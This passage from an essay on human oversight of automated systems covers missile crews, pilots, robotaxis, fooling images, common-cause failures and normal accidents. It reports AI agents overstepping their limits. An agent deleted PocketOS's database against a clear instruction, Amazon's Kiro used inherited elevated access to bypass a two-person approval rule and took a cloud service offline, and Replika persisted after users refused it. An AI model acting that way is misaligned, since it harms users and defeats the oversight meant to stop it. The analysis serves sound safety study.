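The Army also began training crews on cases like those of 2003 and showing them how to question the system's classifications. Under a later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. They can use manual or automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but they typically use automatic.

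The manual-mode rule is a reasonable compromise, since it keeps automatic fire for the threats that leave people the least time. But it still depends on the software to classify targets correctly. In 2003 the system misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile when only an F/A-18 was nearby. Automatic fire is still normal for both types of missile, so the rule alone might not have saved either aircraft.

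### Air France 447

A person on watch can also fail when the machine correctly hands over control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts the crash of Air France Flight 447, drawing partly on the French investigators' report. In 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Brazil to France when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without those readings, so it handed control to the pilots. The flight computer also stopped protecting the aircraft from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

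An alarm alerted the crew to the change. One of the two junior pilots pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose and stalled the plane. Pilots learn early to lower the nose in a stall, but he kept pulling back. The angle of the wings, which should have been about 3 degrees, passed 20 and eventually reached 41.

At that point the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The controls made things worse because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his stick, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

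Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. They had to take over suddenly, and they had to understand the situation before they could correct it. A series of confusing alarms then made it harder to understand. They ran out of time even though they had more than four times as long as the Patriot crew.

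We can't tell from one crash how much of the failure came from lost practice and how much from panic or misleading warnings. But the crash suggests that pilots need regular practice flying without autopilot. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use simulators where that would be absurd. The crash isn't a reason to get rid of autopilots, which Elish agrees have helped make flying much safer.

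### People who supervise AI agents

Unlike pilots and missile crews, most people who supervise AI agents do not train for the job. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how such supervision breaks down. They searched 3,754 records from two public catalogues of AI incidents, as of 17 June 2026, for agents by product name, tag and title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They checked these against the original reports and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure or no breakdown between an agent and the people dealing with it.

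The remaining 695 incidents date from 2016 to 2026. The researchers sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count as several. They also recorded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part at each step, and high if the agent took the lead while people only delegated, approved or observed. The table gives three of the 12 kinds, with percentages of each column's total.

| What went wrong | All incidents (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
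|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people | 152 (21.9%) | 114 (25.2%) | 38 (15.7%) |
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it in time | 60 (8.6%) | 6 (1.3%) | 54 (22.3%) |
| People tried to stop the agent or transfer control, and this failed | 42 (6.0%) | 25 (5.5%) | 17 (7.0%) |

The deletion of PocketOS's database is one of the 54 highly autonomous cases in which nobody could step in. Such cases also occur, though rarely, at low autonomy. Apple's software, for instance, once summarised news alerts into a notification that a darts player had won a championship before the final had taken place. Nobody could check the notification before it reached people's phones.

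Failed attempts to stop an agent make up a similar share of cases at low and high autonomy. At low autonomy, users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them. At high autonomy, an Australian telecoms company's program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Correction can therefore take a long time either because the machine is fast or because the stop command doesn't work.

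These percentages do not show how often agents fail in use, because the catalogues contain only what journalists and others chose to report. The highly autonomous cases also come mostly from recent years, so part of the difference may come from comparing older products with newer ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of the gaps. The gap in the second row is partly a matter of definition, since an agent that works between check-ins leaves fewer chances to interrupt it.

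The figures also can't show whether asking for approval helps, because an agent whose user approves a plan in advance and one whose user sees only a summary afterwards both count as highly autonomous. But Wang and colleagues describe several ways approval can fail. The agent may skip the request, the designers may not have required one for the operation that matters, or the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to check it. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

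Users can also start approving requests without checking them. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every ten days. This is much like watching the dull display in the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cites, except that the user also has to press a button each time and probably wants to get on with the work.

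### The moral crumple zone

When supervision fails, people often blame the supervisor. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation, even though they had little control over the technology.

American news coverage of Flight 447 concentrated on the pilots. It gave much less attention to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the autopilot handles. Elish argues that responsibility has stayed with people even though control has passed partly to machines.

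The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how this can happen within days. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. The driver had not been doing her job. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, notes that she had been looking away from the road for about a third of the trip and that her phone was streaming a television programme.

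But Uber had made her job harder. Five months earlier it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it had no system for checking whether the remaining person was paying attention. Its software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second in case of a false alarm before it alerted her. That left 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 39 miles per hour travels about 3.5 metres. The car's own emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Even an attentive driver could not have responded to that alarm in time, though she might have seen Herzberg earlier by watching the road.

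The supervisor does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and Elish notes that the press blamed the computer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign of a malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish's idea fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado, because the inquiry cleared those who shot the Tornado down. Her idea is useful even where the supervisor was careless, as in Tempe, because punishing that person does not fix the late alarm or the missing second driver.

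### When watching works

One could object that all this evidence comes from accidents. People also catch many errors, but these rarely become public. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogues include few failures caught inside organisations. *Army of None* and other books celebrate Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly judged a missile warning to be false. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls human variability indispensable, because few of the usual safety measures would work without it.

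The objection is right, and Bainbridge would have accepted much of it. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time, and noted that operators working by hand often correct their own mistakes within seconds because they quickly see the results. Whether a supervisor can do the same depends on how much of that time and quick feedback the job preserves.

The first reason is that the operator may not have enough time. Bainbridge thought a person could be left to shut down a process if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She advised against building the process if nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When the time available is between seconds and minutes, well-drilled reactions can give the operator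 more time, but only for failures that the trainers have foreseen.

Supervisors also need information that doesn't come from the machine they are checking, because studying its display more closely can't show them that it is wrong. The Patriot crews had little besides the system's own conclusions. The Register quoted an account of another incident, in which an outside warning came from a technician for the manufacturer, Raytheon, who ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

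The person then needs a way to stop the machine from where they are. Wang and colleagues found that people often regained control only by bypassing the normal controls. In one case, a German man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until the police, called by his neighbours, entered the flat and unplugged it.

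Finally, supervisors need enough practice to know when to doubt the machine. Hawley wants crews to train on difficult cases and learn through experience where the system is reliable, which takes much longer than memorising drills. Requiring a human to be present achieves little on its own. Patriot has operated for about 20 years under a rule demanding "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term and a "warm body" at the console could be enough to satisfy it. Newer legal duties of human oversight could easily have the same weakness.

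Some organisations do stay alert for years. Hawley's examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where people are trained to expect trouble and look for small errors before they grow. This vigilance is hard to sustain, and it can put such groups at odds with the larger organisations they belong to. Hawley did not think the Army's Patriot units had achieved it, even 14 years after the shootdowns.

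## Errors a person would not make

Machines often fail in different situations from people, at tasks so easy for a person that nobody thought to watch for errors. Supervisors therefore miss some errors they would otherwise catch.

People cope with a new situation partly by noticing that it is new. A driver who rounds a bend and finds a herd of cows on the road has probably never practised for this, but will slow down because something is clearly unusual. A machine built for one range of conditions may be unable to detect that it has left that range. Such a machine is brittle because it keeps applying the old rules. Schiaparelli's computer, for example, continued its landing routine after calculating that the lander was underground.

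A more sophisticated machine can handle more conditions, but as Scharre points out, its remaining limits are harder to find.

### Fighter jets at the date line

On 10 February 2007 a group of F-22s, then the US Air Force's newest fighter, was flying from Hawaii to Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) reports that their navigation and communications systems failed when they crossed the international date line. The pilots tried restarting the systems without success, and tanker aircraft had to escort them. *That Deaf, Dumb, and Blind Jet* (2007) reports that there were six jets and that their fuel systems also failed.

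The retired major general Don Shepperd told CNN that "all systems dumped", according to a transcript that Defense Industry Daily published. He thought the jets could have been in real trouble in bad weather. He blamed a couple of lines of code out of millions and said the fix took 48 hours. Scharre cites the same broadcast but says there were eight jets and describes a total computer failure. The failure can't have been total, since the jets flew back to Hawaii.

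Any flight from Hawaii to Japan crosses the date line, so people could easily have foreseen the condition, but testing had not revealed how the software would handle it. One possible cause is the way the program stored longitude. The date line mostly follows the meridian where longitude changes from west to east. If a program stores west as a negative number, then when a jet flies the 20 km or so from 179.9° west to 179.9° east, its stored longitude jumps from −179.9 to +179.9, as if it had gone almost all the way round the world. A navigator who got such a result with pencil and paper would assume an arithmetic mistake and redo the calculation.

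The F-22's systems at least failed obviously, as Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to do. The pilots knew at once that something was wrong, and they had tankers beside them.

### Too many combinations to test

Testers can't try every combination of conditions a machine might meet. Suppose its behaviour depends on 30 conditions, such as rain, darkness or a weak radio signal, each either present or absent. They can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. Testing them all at one per second would take 34 years, and ten more conditions would raise that to about 35,000 years. In practice there are even more cases to test, because speed and temperature have far more than two values, and the order in which things happen can matter too.

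Scharre quotes the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, which reached the same conclusion about autonomous software in 2015. He also reports that typical software has 15 to 50 programming errors per 1,000 lines, and that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35, a later fighter, has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at those low rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though many would presumably be harmless. NASA eliminated the errors in its space shuttle software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and took an enormous amount of labour.

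This hardly excuses the F-22's failure, however, because testers don't need to try every combination to find most faults. Eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for each pair of the 30 conditions. The date line was a single condition, and one simulated flight across it would probably have exposed the problem. But testers can only plan tests for conditions that someone has listed, and people tend to leave off the ones that would give them no trouble themselves, which may be why so many machine errors look stupid afterwards.

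### What the owner asked for and what he wanted

A machine can also fail in ordinary conditions if its instructions leave out something that a person would take for granted. In Wiener's bottle factory, the machinery works correctly. The owner wanted as many bottles as he could sell, but the factory was programmed to make as many as it could. If it makes 50,000 bottles a day and he can sell 40,000, he has about 1.8 million unsold bottles after six months. A human foreman with the same order would have reported the problem when the warehouse filled up, because he would have known that the bottles were meant to be sold.

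Wiener compares the factory to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. A boy uses magic to make a broom carry water while his master is away, and the broom keeps going until the boy is about to drown. According to Wiener, many such tales assume that magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it from a factory as consolation for his son's death in its machinery.

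Wiener also uses the broom to illustrate that a correction can come too late. The boy survives because his master comes back and knows how to stop the broom. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener also uses the *Arabian Nights* tale of a fisherman who frees a genie that has vowed to destroy him. This example fits less well because the genie, unlike the broom, is hostile. After an accident, people can easily confuse the two cases and talk as if a machine that followed its instructions had turned on its owner.

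Wiener expected bad results whenever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose that one has described incompletely to the other. People can leave a great deal unsaid to each other because they share so much background. His most serious example is a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

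People can also disregard an order that makes no sense. In Scharre's example, soldiers who hear a radio order to attack their own side dismiss it as a clumsy enemy trick. Today's AI agents are less literal than Wiener's factory because they fill in much of what the user left out. But they can fill it in wrongly or, as at PocketOS, break a clear instruction.

### Certainty about meaningless pictures

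When a machine learns from examples, nobody writes its rules, so nobody can read through them looking for gaps. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed how strange the gaps could be in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They presented their experiment at a conference in 2015, and people still cite it.

The researchers mainly tested AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories, such as lions and baseballs. For each image, the network gives every category a percentage, and people usually read the highest one as its confidence. The researchers began with random images and changed them at random. Whenever a changed image scored higher in some category than any earlier image had, they kept it and went on changing it.

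In one version they altered individual pixels, which produced images like the static on an old television. This mostly failed, with a median score across the categories of about 22% after 20,000 rounds, but for 45 categories they found images that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. A second version, which drew regular patterns, reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds, with many scores above 99.99%. People shown the images without the labels would not have recognised the objects.

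A person who knows the label can sometimes guess why the network chose it. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images repeated a pattern, and removing some of the copies often lowered the score slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network tended to learn small features and little about how they fit together.

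Their main explanation was that such a network learns only to tell its categories apart. It doesn't learn what photographs in general look like, so it can't register that an image is unlike anything in its training. Imagine a simpler network with two categories, cat and dog. It adds up the evidence for each and converts the totals into a percentage with a standard formula:

confidence in "cat" = e^cat ÷ (e^cat + e^dog)

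If a patch of static gets 9 for cat and 2 for dog, the formula gives 99.9% for cat, because it uses only the difference between the totals and has no term for "neither".

Adding a category for fooling images and training the network again worked fairly well for AlexNet, cutting the median score of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. It didn't help a smaller network that reads handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining. Averaging the scores of three different networks was only a partial defence, because the researchers still found images that scored at least 90% in 231 of the 1,000 categories.

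A long search for high scores produced these images, and a camera would be very unlikely to capture one by chance, so the experiment can't show how often a classifier goes wrong in use. It does show that a score of 99% doesn't guarantee that the network has seen anything similar before. AlexNet was also weak by today's standards, and its first guess was wrong for about 43% of ordinary test photographs. Scharre's more lasting lesson from the experiment is that operators will struggle to predict a machine whose mistakes are so unlike their own.

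### Floods, school buses and hand signals

Robotaxis provide some of the best recent evidence of odd errors. The American company Waymo runs thousands of them with nobody at the wheel. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The car had the information it needed, but its software slowed it down when it should have stopped it.

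Waymo's cars have had trouble in other situations too. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses whose warning lights were flashing, as The Next Web (2026) reports. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a later recall, prompted by cars that had driven past ramp closure signs. On 5 November 2026, three cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

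Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", although the company said nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit in the construction area (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

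Human drivers also pass school buses and drive into floods, sometimes with fatal results, so some of these errors are not unique to machines. But few people would try to overtake a police car that was weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. In most of these cases, someone had temporarily suspended the usual rules of the road, and a driver had to work out what that person wanted.

Such errors can be hard to fix. On the day of the flood, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but this did not make the cars able to handle a flooded road. The software fix for school buses seems to have worked less well. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining that fix in November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was supposedly in place. A growing fleet and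 closer attention might explain part of that, but the fix evidently did not end the problem.

### What Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's automated warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report an attack to headquarters. Instead, he correctly reported a malfunction. According to Scharre, the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

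Petrov drew on two considerations that the warning system did not use. He thought an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense, presumably because it would have left the Soviet Union able to strike back. He also knew the computer system was new and might well have faults.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this knowledge could matter. Suppose that on a given night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. Then only about one alarm in 100 is real. Now suppose that only one real attack in 100 would involve as few as five missiles, while most false alarms are that small. The chance that a five-missile alarm is real falls to about 1 in 10,000.

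A computer could have done this calculation if a programmer had thought of it. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do." It is hard to identify the relevant facts beforehand, among all the others that might turn out to matter. A fixed rule would also have been dangerous, since an enemy who learned that the system ignored small attacks could have launched one.

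People tell the story because it ended well. If the five missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack. A different officer might have followed orders and reported an attack, and nobody knows how headquarters would have responded at a time when some Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for a surprise attack. The Patriot crews of 2003 also received a false warning, and they fired. Finding out whether people are generally safer than machines at this job would require records of many officers handling many alarms, both real and false, and fortunately there have been far too few alarms for that.

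### Driverless cars against human drivers

Road traffic provides a much larger sample. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes the cars' crash rates alongside an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
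| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The gap is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 48% fewer injury crashes. These collisions made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo counts every crash of these kinds that it has to report to the regulator, no matter who was at fault. The human figures come from police records. Waymo weights them toward the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the figure for injury crashes because about 32% of those crashes go unreported. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles.

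The comparison has several limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. The human figures leave out freeways, where the cars drove into construction zones. The cities have little snow. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of them drove older cars. The figures can therefore show that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver, but not that they do better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that have been mapped in advance.

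The sample is also too small for firm conclusions about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an analysis by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would not, so IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that a typical person would have told the police about only 22% of the crashes. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

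The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Deciding which crashes people would have reported also takes some judgement. Still, the figure for injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's own, so the company probably did not get its result by choosing a flattering method. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish how far their cars drive without a person.

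### Fewer errors, in different places

In the worst case, a good driver would have avoided every one of Waymo's injury crashes. Even then, replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and cause 0.67, a net reduction of 3.1. So on the streets these figures cover, the strangeness of the machine's errors is no reason to prefer human drivers. The people the cars injure may not be the people they save, and the injured can fairly complain that any human driver would have stopped. That is a good reason to compensate them and fix the fault, but it hardly justifies accepting more than five times as many injury crashes.

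However, the low average holds only for the mix of conditions in which it was measured. Suppose a car causes 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary traffic and 20 in unusual conditions, while human drivers cause 3.5 and 6. If 1% of the miles are unusual, the car is about five times safer than a person. If 25% are, as might happen in the weeks after an earthquake, the car is more dangerous. The two are equally safe at about 18%. A company that moves its cars to a new city, or onto freeways, can't assume that the old average will still hold.

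Strange errors can also be easier for a person to catch. Anyone with a second to look can see that a patch of static is not a lion. If a machine errs once in 10,000 cases and a person misses one in 100 of those errors, only one case in a million ends in an uncorrected error. This works only if the person has time to look and does not simply accept the machine's answer. People also sometimes overrule a machine that is right.

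Scharre favoured such combinations and took chess as the model. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which people and computers play as a team, and Scharre wrote in 2016 that these teams beat either people or computers alone. But he noted that people added nothing when they had less than a minute per move, and he expected that limit to rise as computers improved. People may help less each year in tasks where the machine has all the relevant information, as in chess. Petrov's task was different because he knew things about American strategy that were not in the satellite data.

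The harm each mistake could do also matters. A driver can cause a crash by braking for no reason or by failing to brake. Petrov's possible mistakes were far less equal. Wrongly dismissing a warning might have weakened the Soviet response to an attack, but wrongly believing one might have started a nuclear war. That is a strong reason to keep a person who can reject the warning, even if the machine is right more often.

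## One flaw in many copies, and systems that set each other off

Companies that build self-driving cars usually build thousands, all running the same software on the same streets. One car's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how many will fail at once, or to what happens when they get in each other's way.

### A thousand copies

If each of 1,000 delivery robots has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day, one breaks down per day on average. If the breakdowns are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely, the daily number stays close to that average. About 37% of days pass with no breakdown, and about one day in 1,700 brings more than five. An owner whose crew can rescue five robots a day will fall behind about once in five years, usually by one robot.

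Now suppose the robots break down only because of a flaw they all share, and something triggers it in all of them on one day in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each robot is as reliable as before, and the average is still one breakdown per day. But the crew has nothing to do for 999 days, then needs 200 days to collect 1,000 stranded robots. A crew ten times larger could rescue 50 robots a day, but it would still need 20 days and would sit idle almost all the time.

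Most real fleets have both shared and independent failures. If only a tenth of each robot's risk comes from the shared flaw, all 1,000 will still stop together about once in 27 years. If every breakdown were independent, ten or more robots would stop on the same day only about once in 25,000 years.

A shared flaw also makes a good safety record less informative. Suppose the fleet runs for 1,000 days without a breakdown. That is a million robot-days, and if failures were independent, it would be overwhelming evidence that each robot's daily chance of failing was below 1 in 1,000. But a fleet with the shared flaw has a 37% chance of the same record, because it has only one chance to fail each day, however many robots are running. Similarly, Waymo's good crash record is weak evidence about emergencies that affect a whole city, because the cars have been through very few of them.

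### Robotaxis that stop together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan, China, began calling the police about driverless taxis that had stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. iFeng Tech (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped, while the AI Incident Database gives a figure of 100 or more. Many stopped on the city's ring roads, where other drivers rear-ended some of them. Police reported no injuries.

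According to iFeng Tech, the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. This is plausible but unconfirmed. The police's first finding was only a "system failure", and FintecDaily (2026) reported in September that Baidu still had not published the specific cause.

The rescue was slow, as one would expect from the arithmetic. According to one passenger's account, repeated by FintecDaily, a message on the car's screen said staff would arrive in about five minutes, which may well be realistic when one car breaks down. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee and got out. Others fared worse, and iFeng Tech reports that one was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours until traffic police arrived.

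China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months after the failure (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). In June, officials finished drafting a compulsory national standard that would require cars to handle a lost connection themselves, without remote staff. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August.

Waymo had a related failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo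 said the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They can keep up with 19 a minute, but at 50 a minute the queue grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. This can happen without any car malfunctioning, if enough cars need the same few people at the same time.

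Stopping is often the safest response when one self-driving car can't process a situation, but a hundred stopped cars can block a road, even to the people coming to move them. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stranded Waymo cars were blocking others, and that staff may struggle to clear such a jam if their system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that the power cut had also taken down mobile networks, and that an earthquake or a fire could stop hundreds of cars at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). That seems reasonable,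 since driving more miles on ordinary days can't provide that evidence.

Machines that share a flaw fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at once. *Waymo to recall over 3,800 robotaxis* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones covered 3,871 robotaxis, and *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC11, 2026) adds that all of them had the flaw. But a car went wrong only when it came to such a zone, so the company saw a handful of incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix instead of thousands on one day.

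One good update can also repair every copy, which nobody can do for human drivers. But a bad update can spread just as widely. When Knight Capital's technicians tried to fix a fault on one server, they spread it to the other seven.

### A whole arsenal with the same fault

Scharre applies this reasoning to weapons. He wants militaries to consider the "aggregate damage potential" of every weapon of a given type in operation, as well as the damage a single one could do, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them. If one drone with six missiles can hit six wrong targets before anyone stops it, 200 identical drones can hit 1,200. His worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

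An enemy may be the most likely cause of many weapons failing at once from the same flaw. Accidental triggers, such as an odd combination of weather and terrain, tend to affect a few weapons at a time. An enemy who discovers the flaw can wait for the most damaging moment and then trigger it everywhere. The enemy might not need to break into the software, because if the weapons react predictably to some signal, sending that signal is enough.

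According to Scharre, people are less prone to mass failure because they differ from one another. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands are very unlikely to make the same one. This is mostly right, though training and equipment make people more alike than he suggests. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the system, and any of them might have seen the same false icon for a descending Tornado. About 60 batteries took part in the invasion, so the mistake could have happened again. The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone.

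People could see the results and change the rules between shots, which kept the Patriot errors from multiplying. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. He can't show this from two cases, but the F-16 incident makes it easier to believe.

### Accidents that nobody could have followed

Machines that don't share a flaw can still fail one after another, because each affects the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems such accidents are bound to happen eventually. He called them normal accidents, however rare they are, because they follow from how people have put the system together, even if every part meets a high standard.

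Perrow's theory applies to systems that meet two conditions. The first is complex interaction, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to step in. A university has plenty of complex interaction, but if a timetable clash leaves two classes in one room, people have time to sort it out. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but a jam is easy to understand. Perrow worried about systems with both, such as nuclear power plants.

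Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A seal leaked, and moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water couldn't get through. A light on the control panel would have shown operators this, but a repair tag for other equipment was hanging over it.

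The reactor overheated and shut itself down, as its designers intended. But a reactor core stays hot after the nuclear reaction stops, so the pressure kept rising. A relief valve opened to let out steam, also as intended, but then stuck open. Its indicator light failed too, so within 13 seconds the reactor was losing cooling water without the operators knowing.

The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. They had about 2,000 alarms in the control room and could not tell which instruments were reliable. Much as at Knight Capital, they had a great deal of information but could not work out what was happening, and some of their actions in the meantime made matters worse. Nobody was killed, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

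Perrow's theory gives a reason for caution about adding safety devices after such an accident, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. A system of 50 parts has 1,225 possible pairs, and a fifty-first part adds 50 more. Most pairs will never matter, but designers have to work out which ones do. At Three Mile Island, the stuck relief valve and its misleading light were both safety devices. The rule that kept Patriot launchers on standby was meant to prevent another shootdown, but it helped to cause one.

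A single event can also disable all of a system's backups. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup generators when an earthquake cut off its power in 2011. If each had a 1-in-100 chance of failing independently, the chance of losing any particular 12 would be one in a trillion trillion. But the generators stood on low ground behind a 30-foot wall, and the earthquake sent waves of more than 40 feet over it, disabling 12 of them at once. More generators in the same place would have flooded too, but one on a hill might have kept running.

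Safety devices are still worth having. The automatic shutdown at Three Mile Island stopped the nuclear reaction, and the accident would presumably have been far worse without it. The theory is also hard to test. Anything with a fixed chance of happening will happen eventually, so "inevitable over a long enough time" fits both a system that fails every ten years and one that fails every 100,000. Scharre accepts that people often can't estimate the failure rate accurately, but without some estimate they can hardly decide whether to build the system.

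### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems setting each other off comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, then recovered most of it almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

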